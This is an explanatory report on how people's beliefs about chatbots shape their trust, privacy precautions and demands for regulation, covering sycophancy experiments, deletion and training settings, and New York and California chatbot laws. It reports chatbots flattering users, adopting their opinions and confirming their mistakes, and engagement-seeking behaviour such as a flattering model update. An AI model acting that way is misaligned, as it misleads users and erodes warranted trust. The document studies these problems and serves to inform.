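People who think a chatbot agrees with them because they are right will become more confident in both the chatbot and themselves. Those who think it is mirroring them, or flattering them to keep them talking, have reason to discount its agreement, but they may also dismiss praise they deserve.

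In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Two chatbots adopted the participant's opinion, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one complimented the participant and the other stayed neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
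|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. People who found a chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. The neutral, agreeable chatbot had instructions to take the user's side, but one participant who had talked to it said he didn't think it was programmed to agree: "I think I was making good points". By contrast, 26 participants were rightly suspicious of the chatbot that both agreed with users and complimented them, and one compared it to a "yes man".

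Obvious flattery may therefore be less dangerous than agreement in a neutral tone, which would fit with the novices' failure to notice a chatbot's sycophancy. But the evidence is modest. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The experiment also couldn't show whether people trusted the chatbot too much, because opinions about driverless cars have no correct answers.

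Flattery may also work differently when a chatbot argues with people. Jones and colleagues found that, of the persuasive strategies their assistants used, flattering the participant correlated most strongly with success. But the assistants may have complimented people more when they were already being persuaded.

Believing that a chatbot learns from its users can also lead people to trust it too much, because they may assume that its next answer will be better after they correct it. Among Zhan and colleagues' interviewees who tried correcting ChatGPT, four saw an improvement and five did not. The improvements all came after explicit instructions. Zhan and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the corrected answers more.

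### Is the theory the cause?

Few studies measure what people believe about how a chatbot works, change that belief and then observe whether they follow its answers. The video experiments came close to this design. Overall reliance hardly differed between groups, but people who had watched the machine video were warier of contradictory answers. People's theories may therefore have more effect on which answers they question than on how many they accept.

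People may prefer a chatbot's advice to a person's for reasons other than a theory about chatbots. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, participants followed LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. They may have trusted machines more, or the LLMs may have given better arguments. In the first experiment, the instructions mentioned only "an advisor", so some participants may not have been thinking about chatbots.

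People may also accept wrong answers because checking takes effort. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that they may skip checking when a task demands more time or thought than they can spare. A user who understands that a chatbot predicts words can still accept a wrong figure when a deadline is close. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the participants who best resisted persuasion scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

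## Do people's precautions work?

People's theories about chatbots also affect what they tell a chatbot and how they word their questions. Most of the precautions researchers have studied are meant to protect personal information or to get a less flattering reply.

### How many people protect their privacy?

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Respondents had taken an average of 1.4 out of eight possible precautions. Of the respondents, 31% had deleted chats, 27% had removed sensitive details from a prompt, and 24% said they had read the privacy policy. Only 61 people knew they could opt out of having their chats used for training, and 15 (7%) had done so.

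Many may have seen no need to opt out, since 74% were at most slightly concerned about training. But many respondents also misunderstood the options. While 54% correctly answered that opting out keeps their data out of future training but doesn't remove what the model has already learned, 36% thought it would do both, and 10% thought it would have no effect. 53% believed that deleting their chat history would eventually remove what the model had learned from it, including 32% who expected this to happen immediately. Neither question seems to have offered a "don't know" option, so some of these answers may be guesses.

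Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American users recruited through social media and acquaintances. Of these, 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a chat, though this doesn't tell us how many did. They were more careful about what they typed, with 95% hesitant to share a credit card number, 91% a social security number and 70% medical information.

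In the UK survey, only 21% of respondents were completely unwilling to share their medical history. The questions differed, and Malki and colleagues told people to assume the information was relevant to their task. So someone may want to keep a diagnosis private in general but still type it in when she wants advice about it.

### What each measure removes

Suppose the woman with coeliac disease regrets telling ChatGPT about it, or is wondering whether to. OpenAI's help pages, including *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, describe what the first four measures in this table do, as the pages stood in October and November 2026.

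| Measure | What it removes or prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the chat | The saved chat, usually within 30 days | Saved memories, separately saved files and models already trained on the chat |
| Turning memory off | Personalised replies based on remembered details | The chats themselves and their possible use in training |
| Opting out of training | Training on new chats | Chat history, memory and models already trained |
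| Using a temporary chat | An entry in the history, new memories and training | A copy for up to 30 days |
| Leaving out her name | Her name in the text of the chat | Her account details and everything else she writes |

Deleting a chat may not be enough to make ChatGPT forget a diagnosis mentioned in it. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any files that mention the diagnosis, and to disconnect any app that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the diagnosis but deletes none of these sources.

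If she turns memory off but keeps the chat, ChatGPT may create a new memory from that chat when she turns memory back on. OpenAI also says that, even with memory off, ChatGPT can use limited context from earlier chats for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Opting out of training has exceptions that are easy to miss. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. So someone who rates a reply to report flattery may undo a privacy precaution. OpenAI also says that voice conversations have a separate training control. The effect of opting out can also vary by company. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations from training, whereas Anthropic stated in July 2026 that turning the setting off also keeps a user's earlier chats out of future training.

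A temporary chat does more than any other setting, but she has to choose it, with or without personalisation, before she mentions the diagnosis. If she later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and her usual memory and training settings apply. If she uses a customised version of ChatGPT that sends information to another company, that company may keep it longer than 30 days.

Other people may still read a temporary chat. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that the company keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them. But human reviewers may help Google check them for safety.

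Leaving a name out of a chat works differently from the settings, because the company can't store, read or train on a name it never receives. A model trained on the chat also couldn't memorise a link between her name and her illness, which it would need in order to reveal her diagnosis to a stranger. But OpenAI still knows whose account the chat belongs to, and ChatGPT may use the account name when it is relevant.

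Other details can identify her. Suppose 1% of the 50,000 people in her town have coeliac disease, 2% are teachers and 3% have twins. If these facts are unrelated, all three would apply to only 0.3 people on average. Someone who reads the chat and knows a teacher in the town with coeliac disease and twins has almost certainly identified her. The model may also be able to work out things she didn't write. Gumusel and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred people's location, income and gender from prompts and public information.

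Most of the UK respondents who described removing details felt this was enough. One wrote that chatbots can't threaten your privacy "as long as you keep anything personal to yourself". Six others had found that vaguer prompts produced less relevant answers. In the recipe example, the woman could leave out her name, job and children, but she would have to mention gluten to get a useful answer, and that hints at her diagnosis.

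### Why deleting a chat doesn't change a trained model

Deleting a chat removes a stored copy of the text. If the company has already trained a model on the chat, deleting it doesn't reverse the slight changes that training made to the model's weights, and the weights contain no record of which changes came from which chat.

Even with such a record, the company couldn't undo her chat's effect by subtracting the change it made. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each chat moves it halfway towards some target. Her chat has a target of 1 and moves the weight to 0.5, and the next chat has a target of 2 and moves it to 1.25. Without her chat, the weight would have ended at 1. But subtracting the 0.5 that her chat added leaves 0.75, because her chat also affected the size of the next step. In a real model, billions of weights go through a long series of such steps.

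The reliable way to remove the chat's influence is to retrain the model without that chat, which is far too expensive for each request. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning" methods that try to remove particular data from a trained model. Malki and colleagues reported in 2025 that their performance on LLMs was questionable and that no company had adopted these methods widely.

Deleting a chat before training starts is much more effective than deleting it afterwards. Anthropic will not use a deleted chat to train future models, but training runs already under way will still include it. One ordinary chat has so little influence on a trained model that what the model keeps is rarely a serious risk. For most people, the bigger risk is the copies that staff, a court or someone with their password could read, and deletion removes most of those.

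### Can users get a less flattering answer?

The Reddit users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* described many ways of getting ChatGPT to be more critical. The study did not test whether these work, but other research is relevant to several of them.

One user avoided hinting at the answer he wanted so that ChatGPT "can't predict what you want to hear". This precaution follows from the mirror theory and has the best support. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied how users expressed a view and found that models were substantially more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and that sycophancy rose with the certainty users expressed. Turning statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

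To avoid swaying a model's answer, a user has to leave out their preference, not just add a question after it. In Parikh's tests, models agreed more often when "I've settled on Willow" came before the question.

But leaving out too much can make the answer worse. The same Reddit user compared two questions about bananas. In the first, he said he felt unwell after eating one and asked whether bananas were an allergen. In the second, he asked only about their benefits and drawbacks. He preferred the balanced answer to the second, but that answer could not take his symptoms into account, and they might have mattered most. A better question would describe the symptoms and ask what could cause them, without suggesting an allergy.

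Some users pretended to be someone else to see whether ChatGPT's opinion changed. A related trick is to present your own work as another person's to keep the chatbot from flattering you. Experiments with factual claims give mixed support for this. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared opinions stated in the first person with the same opinions attributed to a third person, such as a computer science professor. The first-person versions made models more sycophantic, as Seo and colleagues report.

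In experiments, it mattered whom the user named. A wrong answer introduced with "An expert in this area said" reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than one introduced with a plain "I think". Wrong answers attributed to ChatGPT reduced it less than those attributed to some other sources. Someone who wants an honest opinion of a business plan would therefore do better not to say that it came from a successful investor. Attributing it to a despised rival might make the chatbot too harsh, if it goes along with the user's apparent contempt. But none of these experiments asked models to judge a plan or an essay, so we don't know how well changing the attribution works for that.

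Custom instructions, which ChatGPT adds to each new conversation, were another popular remedy. Short ones are unreliable. *SWAYed by False Premises* added "Do not be sycophantic" and an instruction to ignore the user's premise to prompts that contained a leading remark. This reduced sycophancy in some models, including Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, but did not eliminate it in any of them, and it made some others more sycophantic.

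One Reddit user tried to explain why such instructions fail by comparing ChatGPT to a toddler who hears "don't do X" and notices only the X. He recommended telling ChatGPT what to do instead. The comparison poorly describes how a model processes text, but the advice may still be sensible.

*FIGS* (2026) tested more detailed instructions, such as to hold a position under pressure and to draw proportionate conclusions. One version added an instruction to use a neutral, factual tone. Another added instructions to show proportionate warmth and to acknowledge what the user had disclosed. The warm version reduced sycophancy in all four models tested without making them worse at acknowledging disclosures.

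The factual version reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 percentage points, but it also made models fail more often to give suitable acknowledgement. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, became 17.5 points less sycophantic than with the warm version but failed in this way 40.9 points more often. That may suit a user who wants code reviewed, but probably not someone describing a bereavement. The researchers adjusted the warm instructions to do well on their own scoring system, so the results show what careful wording can achieve, and users who write their own instructions probably won't do as well.

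Users also compared ChatGPT with other chatbots, and one recommended checking at least three independent sources. Chatbots differ enough for this to be useful, but their answers are not independent if every prompt contains the same hint. Suppose each of three chatbots approves a bad plan 60% of the time when the user sounds keen. All three would approve it 22% of the time (0.6<sup>3</sup>) if their mistakes were unrelated, but 60% of the time if the keen wording always led them to make the mistake together. Comparing chatbots therefore works better with a neutral question.

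Anthropic also advises users to start a new conversation. Jain and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can help, but that memory profiles can increase sycophancy even more than past conversations do. Someone who starts a new chat with memory on may therefore still get sycophantic answers, so an unpersonalised temporary chat is safer.

Other Reddit users skipped the chatbot's compliments. This saves time, but it doesn't help when the chatbot has also changed its advice to suit the user. It would not have helped the novice programmers whose chatbot confirmed their mistakes.

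### When a wrong theory leads to a good precaution

Rick Wash studied the same problem in home computer security. For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), he interviewed 33 people and identified eight folk models of viruses and hackers. Some interviewees thought of hackers as burglars who look for personal and financial information on any computer they can get into. Others thought hackers target only "big fish", such as rich people or large organisations, and so saw little need to protect themselves.

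Neither model accounts for botnets, networks of hijacked home computers that criminals use to attack others. These criminals may not care what is on a particular computer. But someone who fears burglars has reason to install security software, which can also stop criminals from adding the computer to a botnet. Wash argued that a folk model can lead to good security decisions without being technically correct. His evidence came from interviews, so it tells us more about how people justified their precautions than about how well they were protected.

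A mistaken belief about chatbots can still lead to a useful precaution. A lawyer may wrongly believe that a chatbot learns from every message immediately and might repeat it to the next user. If she therefore leaves out her clients' names, she also protects them from risks she hasn't considered, such as staff reading the chat while investigating abuse or a thief getting into her account. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review or use.

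Other wrong theories make people feel safer than they are. A doctor who thinks a chat is the only copy of a conversation may type in a patient's history, planning to delete it afterwards. The chat will disappear from his account, but a saved memory may remain, and the company may already have used the text for training. His theory makes him less careful about what he types, when leaving the history out was the only way to keep it completely private.

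One of Malki and colleagues' respondents expressed a belief similar to Wash's "big fish" model when she wrote, "I assume I have no protections other than safety in numbers". This is a fair description of training, where her chats are among millions, but being one of many users doesn't protect her from someone who has her password.

A wrong theory can also lead people to give up a useful feature without getting the protection they wanted. Someone who turns off ChatGPT's memory to keep her chats out of training will have to repeat details such as her diet in each new chat, while OpenAI can still train on what she writes. Turning off the training setting instead would have kept her chats out of training and let her keep the memory.

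She may have got the idea from an older version of the product. OpenAI once linked training to chat history, and promised in a policy that Malki and colleagues quote not to train on new conversations "while history is disabled". People who learned that rule may still avoid saved chats, although they can now keep their history and opt out of training.

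## Do the rules people ask for fit how chatbots work?

Users can delete chats and reword their questions, but they can't change how a company trains a chatbot or which version it releases. Many want the government to step in. In early 2026, 65% of Americans surveyed by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### What people ask for

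Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults to open-ended questions about AI. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation.

People who want regulation may still doubt that it will work. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*). In a CNN poll of 2,480 adults, 69% trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*).

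Most polls ask about regulation in general, which could mean almost any rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, asked more specific questions in a survey of over 2,000 registered voters, apparently in February 2025. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* reports that 61% said it was unacceptable for companies to offer chatbots "designed to form romantic or erotic relationships", and 82% agreed that the law should keep under-16s away from them.

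The word "designed" in the question implies that the company intended the chatbot's behavior. But a general-purpose chatbot can become romantic because the user leads it there, even if nobody designed it to. So we can't infer from the 82% what voters would want done about ChatGPT. Pew takes no policy positions, so there is less reason to suspect that it wanted a particular answer.

### Do theories about chatbots drive these demands?

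There is very little evidence that the rules people ask for fit how chatbots work. None of these results links a person's beliefs about how chatbots work to the rules that person supports. Searchlight's public dataset covers both beliefs about how AI works and attitudes toward it, so researchers could use it to test whether the two are correlated, but not whether one causes the other.

Pew's figures suggest that confidence in AI regulation depends more on party loyalty than on any theory of chatbots. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Guskin and Schreier suggest this may be because a Republican replaced a Democrat as president. The two parties' understanding of chatbots seems unlikely to have changed in opposite directions.

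Views on regulation also differ by how often people use AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whose judgement people would trust more on AI regulation. Overall, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the chief executive of an AI company, and 40% weren't sure. Daily users of AI preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%. These users may know more about AI, like it more or work in jobs that depend on it. Better knowledge is not an obvious explanation, since regular users did no better than others on Searchlight's question about how chatbots answer.

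Believing that AI has a mind could lead people to oppose rules or to want them. Someone who thinks her companion chatbot has feelings might oppose a law that could shut it down, or might want strict limits on what the company can do to it. To test the effect of this belief, researchers would need to change some people's beliefs and then ask everyone about the same rules. The trials of AI-literacy lessons instead measured how people prompted chatbots and how easily chatbots persuaded them.

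### Would a ban on engagement features work?

Legislators have already tried to address the complaint about engagement through legislation. An early version of California's SB 243, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025, would have required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to stop them "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed this requirement before the bill became law, according to the bill's digest at CalMatters.

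The clause would have covered a companion that said "You're leaving already?", regardless of why it said so. But a good answer also encourages people to use a chatbot again, and almost any question encourages a response. It is also unclear whether the clause would have covered a company that picks the version with the most return visits, since the clause was about the chatbot's behavior rather than the company's choices.

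New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes ChatGPT as well as companion apps, but the law exempts tools such as customer-service bots that can't discuss anything else.

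One of the 12 bans applies to outputs that optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's "safety guardrails". This is awkward because optimisation happens when a company trains a model or compares versions, not in a single output. A clingy goodbye looks the same whether it comes from a reward for return visits or from a character's script. The ban also depends on guardrails that the company largely writes.

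Another, much simpler ban forbids outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Suppose OpenAI had released HH, its flattering update of April 2025, to New York teenagers under this law. Lawyers could argue about whether training on thumbs-up ratings, or choosing HH after seeing its return rates, counts as optimising for engagement. The flattery ban would apply to HH's praise in either case, because it regulates the behaviour and doesn't require proof of why it arose.

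It is hard to decide what counts as flattery or sycophancy because the law defines neither, and one reply is rarely enough to tell. "Yes, Willow is the better choice" is sycophantic only if the chatbot would have said something else to a user who had not already chosen Willow. Almost every chatbot on the market might break the law by Parikh's test, which compared answers to different wordings.

A strict ban also fits badly with a system that picks its words partly by chance. If 10,000 teenagers each receive 20 replies a day and one reply in a thousand is flattering, the chatbot gives 200 flattering replies a day. The law allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so if a court counted each flattering reply as a violation, the company could owe up to $5 million a day, even though its chatbot almost never flatters. New York's attorney general, who enforces the law, can write rules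 that might set a more workable standard. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), had a narrower ban on flattery, which applied only when a chatbot put flattery before the user's safety. It made both developers and the operators who offer chatbots to the public responsible, whereas the final law makes only operators liable for offering the banned features. OpenAI both develops and operates ChatGPT, but a small company that rents a model usually can't retrain it. It can change the system prompt, add filters or switch models.

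California chose a different approach in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A time limit shortens long sessions whatever their cause, but it does little to reduce return visits, because a teenager who reaches the limit every day is still a daily user.

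SB 1119 also requires a yearly assessment of risks to children and an independent audit, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). An auditor may be able to see things users can't, such as which reward signals a company used and why it chose one version over another. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists what outsiders still didn't know about HH three months after its release, including who approved it, which safety measures OpenAI checked and what score a model needed for release. Records of these decisions would show whether a company chose engagement over safety. How much SB 1119 helps will depend on whether auditors examine those records or only the finished chatbot.

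There is no comparable federal law. Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI and that President Trump has warned states not to regulate it. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026.

### What can rules on memory and deletion reach?

People who ask for a right to delete their data probably want the chatbot to forget them. Such a right can get saved chats and product memory deleted, but in practice it can't remove what a model learned during training.

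New York's law lets a court order a company that breaks it to destroy unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data". Destroying a model removes what it learned from a teenager's chats, along with everything else it learned. A court might order this for a small companion app that trained mainly on such chats, but it is hard to imagine a court doing so for a model if the chats were a billionth of its training text. The threat may be more useful for deterring companies from training on the chats at all.

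The law also bars a chatbot from using facts about a minor's health, or other "matters personal to the user", that the minor shared more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. This rule fits the technology well because it applies when the product puts old information into the context window, so nobody has to find a fact inside the weights.

However, Hochul described the law as stopping chatbots from keeping sensitive information about minors' health, whereas this clause only stops them from using it. A company could apparently still keep the information in its logs. The clause covers what happens "during" an interaction, so it also doesn't clearly prevent the company from training on the chat afterwards. A parent who took the governor's description literally might think a child's diagnosis had been deleted when the chatbot was only barred from using it.

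The restriction also has drawbacks. A 16-year-old with coeliac disease would have to mention it again every time she wanted a recipe. More seriously, if a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he wants to hurt himself and asks about painkillers on Tuesday, the chatbot should take Monday's conversation into account. The clause has no safety exception. Courts or the attorney general may infer one, but as written the clause could forbid the most valuable use of a chatbot's memory.

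### What does "this is an AI" correct?

As enacted, SB 243 requires a notice that a companion chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows. Minors must get the notice in any case, along with periodic reminders and suggestions to take a break, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

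These notices correct the belief that a person is typing the replies, which few of Searchlight's respondents held. They matter more when a scammer or a company passes a chatbot off as a person, but most people who open ChatGPT already know it is a chatbot. These users can read "this is an AI" and still think it looks answers up, agrees with them because they are right, or forgets everything they delete.

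The notice doesn't settle whether the chatbot has a mind either, since someone can believe that it is both artificial and conscious. New York's law tries to deal with this by banning features that deceive minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". That wording assumes chatbots aren't sentient, which is an open question. It would have been enough to ban chatbots from claiming feelings that nobody can verify.

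The same law bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional" character who is human or has human emotions. That would stop a companion chatbot from posing as a teenager's boyfriend. Read literally, it would also stop ChatGPT from playing Juliet for a pupil rehearsing Romeo. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying document, objected that an earlier version banned normal and useful behaviour, including in homework tools. Businesses have an interest in weak rules, but the Juliet example suggests that the objection was reasonable. Legislators dropped one odd provision from the first version, which would have stopped chatbots from using "I", "my" and "me" to describe themselves.

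### Publishers make similar mistakes

Like legislators, some publishers and professional associations base their chatbot rules on shaky assumptions. Lin examined the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations as they stood in April 2026. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science warned that some models have no information from after the year their training data ends. Lin objects that a product with a search tool can find newer information, so authors should ask what the particular system had access to and how its claims were checked.

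Both organisations also stated that AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would instead ask which tasks a system does reliably. This is his best example, because the policies present a contested claim about minds as fact even though their rules don't depend on it. An editor can require authors to take responsibility for their arguments whether or not a machine can think critically.

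Some of Lin's other criticisms are less convincing. The APS warned that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". He thinks this warning encourages people to see the models as mere spinners of text. But the APS wrote only that models can do this, which is true, and an author who takes the warning seriously will check the science. The warning about training data also covered only "some" models.

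Lin accepts that the policies are right to require disclosure, checked citations and confidentiality. So a sound rule can rest on a poor explanation, but the explanation does harm when it determines what the rule covers. After lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* submitted cases that a chatbot had invented, some American courts ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI. That order applies even to a lawyer who only used AI to tidy up his grammar, and it doesn't stop a lawyer who discloses AI use but checks nothing from citing a case that doesn't exist. Courts would deal with the actual problem by ordering lawyers to confirm that every case they cite is real.

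People may ignore even a well-aimed rule. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. Authors rarely disclosed using AI, and as far as the researchers could detect, AI-assisted writing was as common in journals with a policy as in those without.

### Do voters need to know how chatbots work?

One could reply that voters don't need to understand how chatbots work to ask for rules about them, just as they don't need to understand engines to vote for speed limits. A parent whose child spends every evening with a romantic chatbot can see the harm without knowing what a reward signal is. Voters also know that a company selling advertising earns more when people stay longer, and they would be right to want someone to monitor it.

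This reply works well when people ask for an outcome, but less well when they ask for a particular remedy. "Don't let chatbots flatter children" is a reasonable demand whether flattery comes from raters, ratings or a system prompt, and so is "don't let them encourage self-harm". But a voter who wants a delete button because she thinks it will remove her data from the model, or a warning label because she thinks it will stop teenagers from getting attached, may be no safer if she gets it.

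Experts can choose the remedies instead, as they do for cars. But voters then have to trust the people who choose, and two thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Voters also need to see whether a rule has worked. Anyone can look up how many people died on the roads last year, but California will keep the audit reports on its chatbots confidential.
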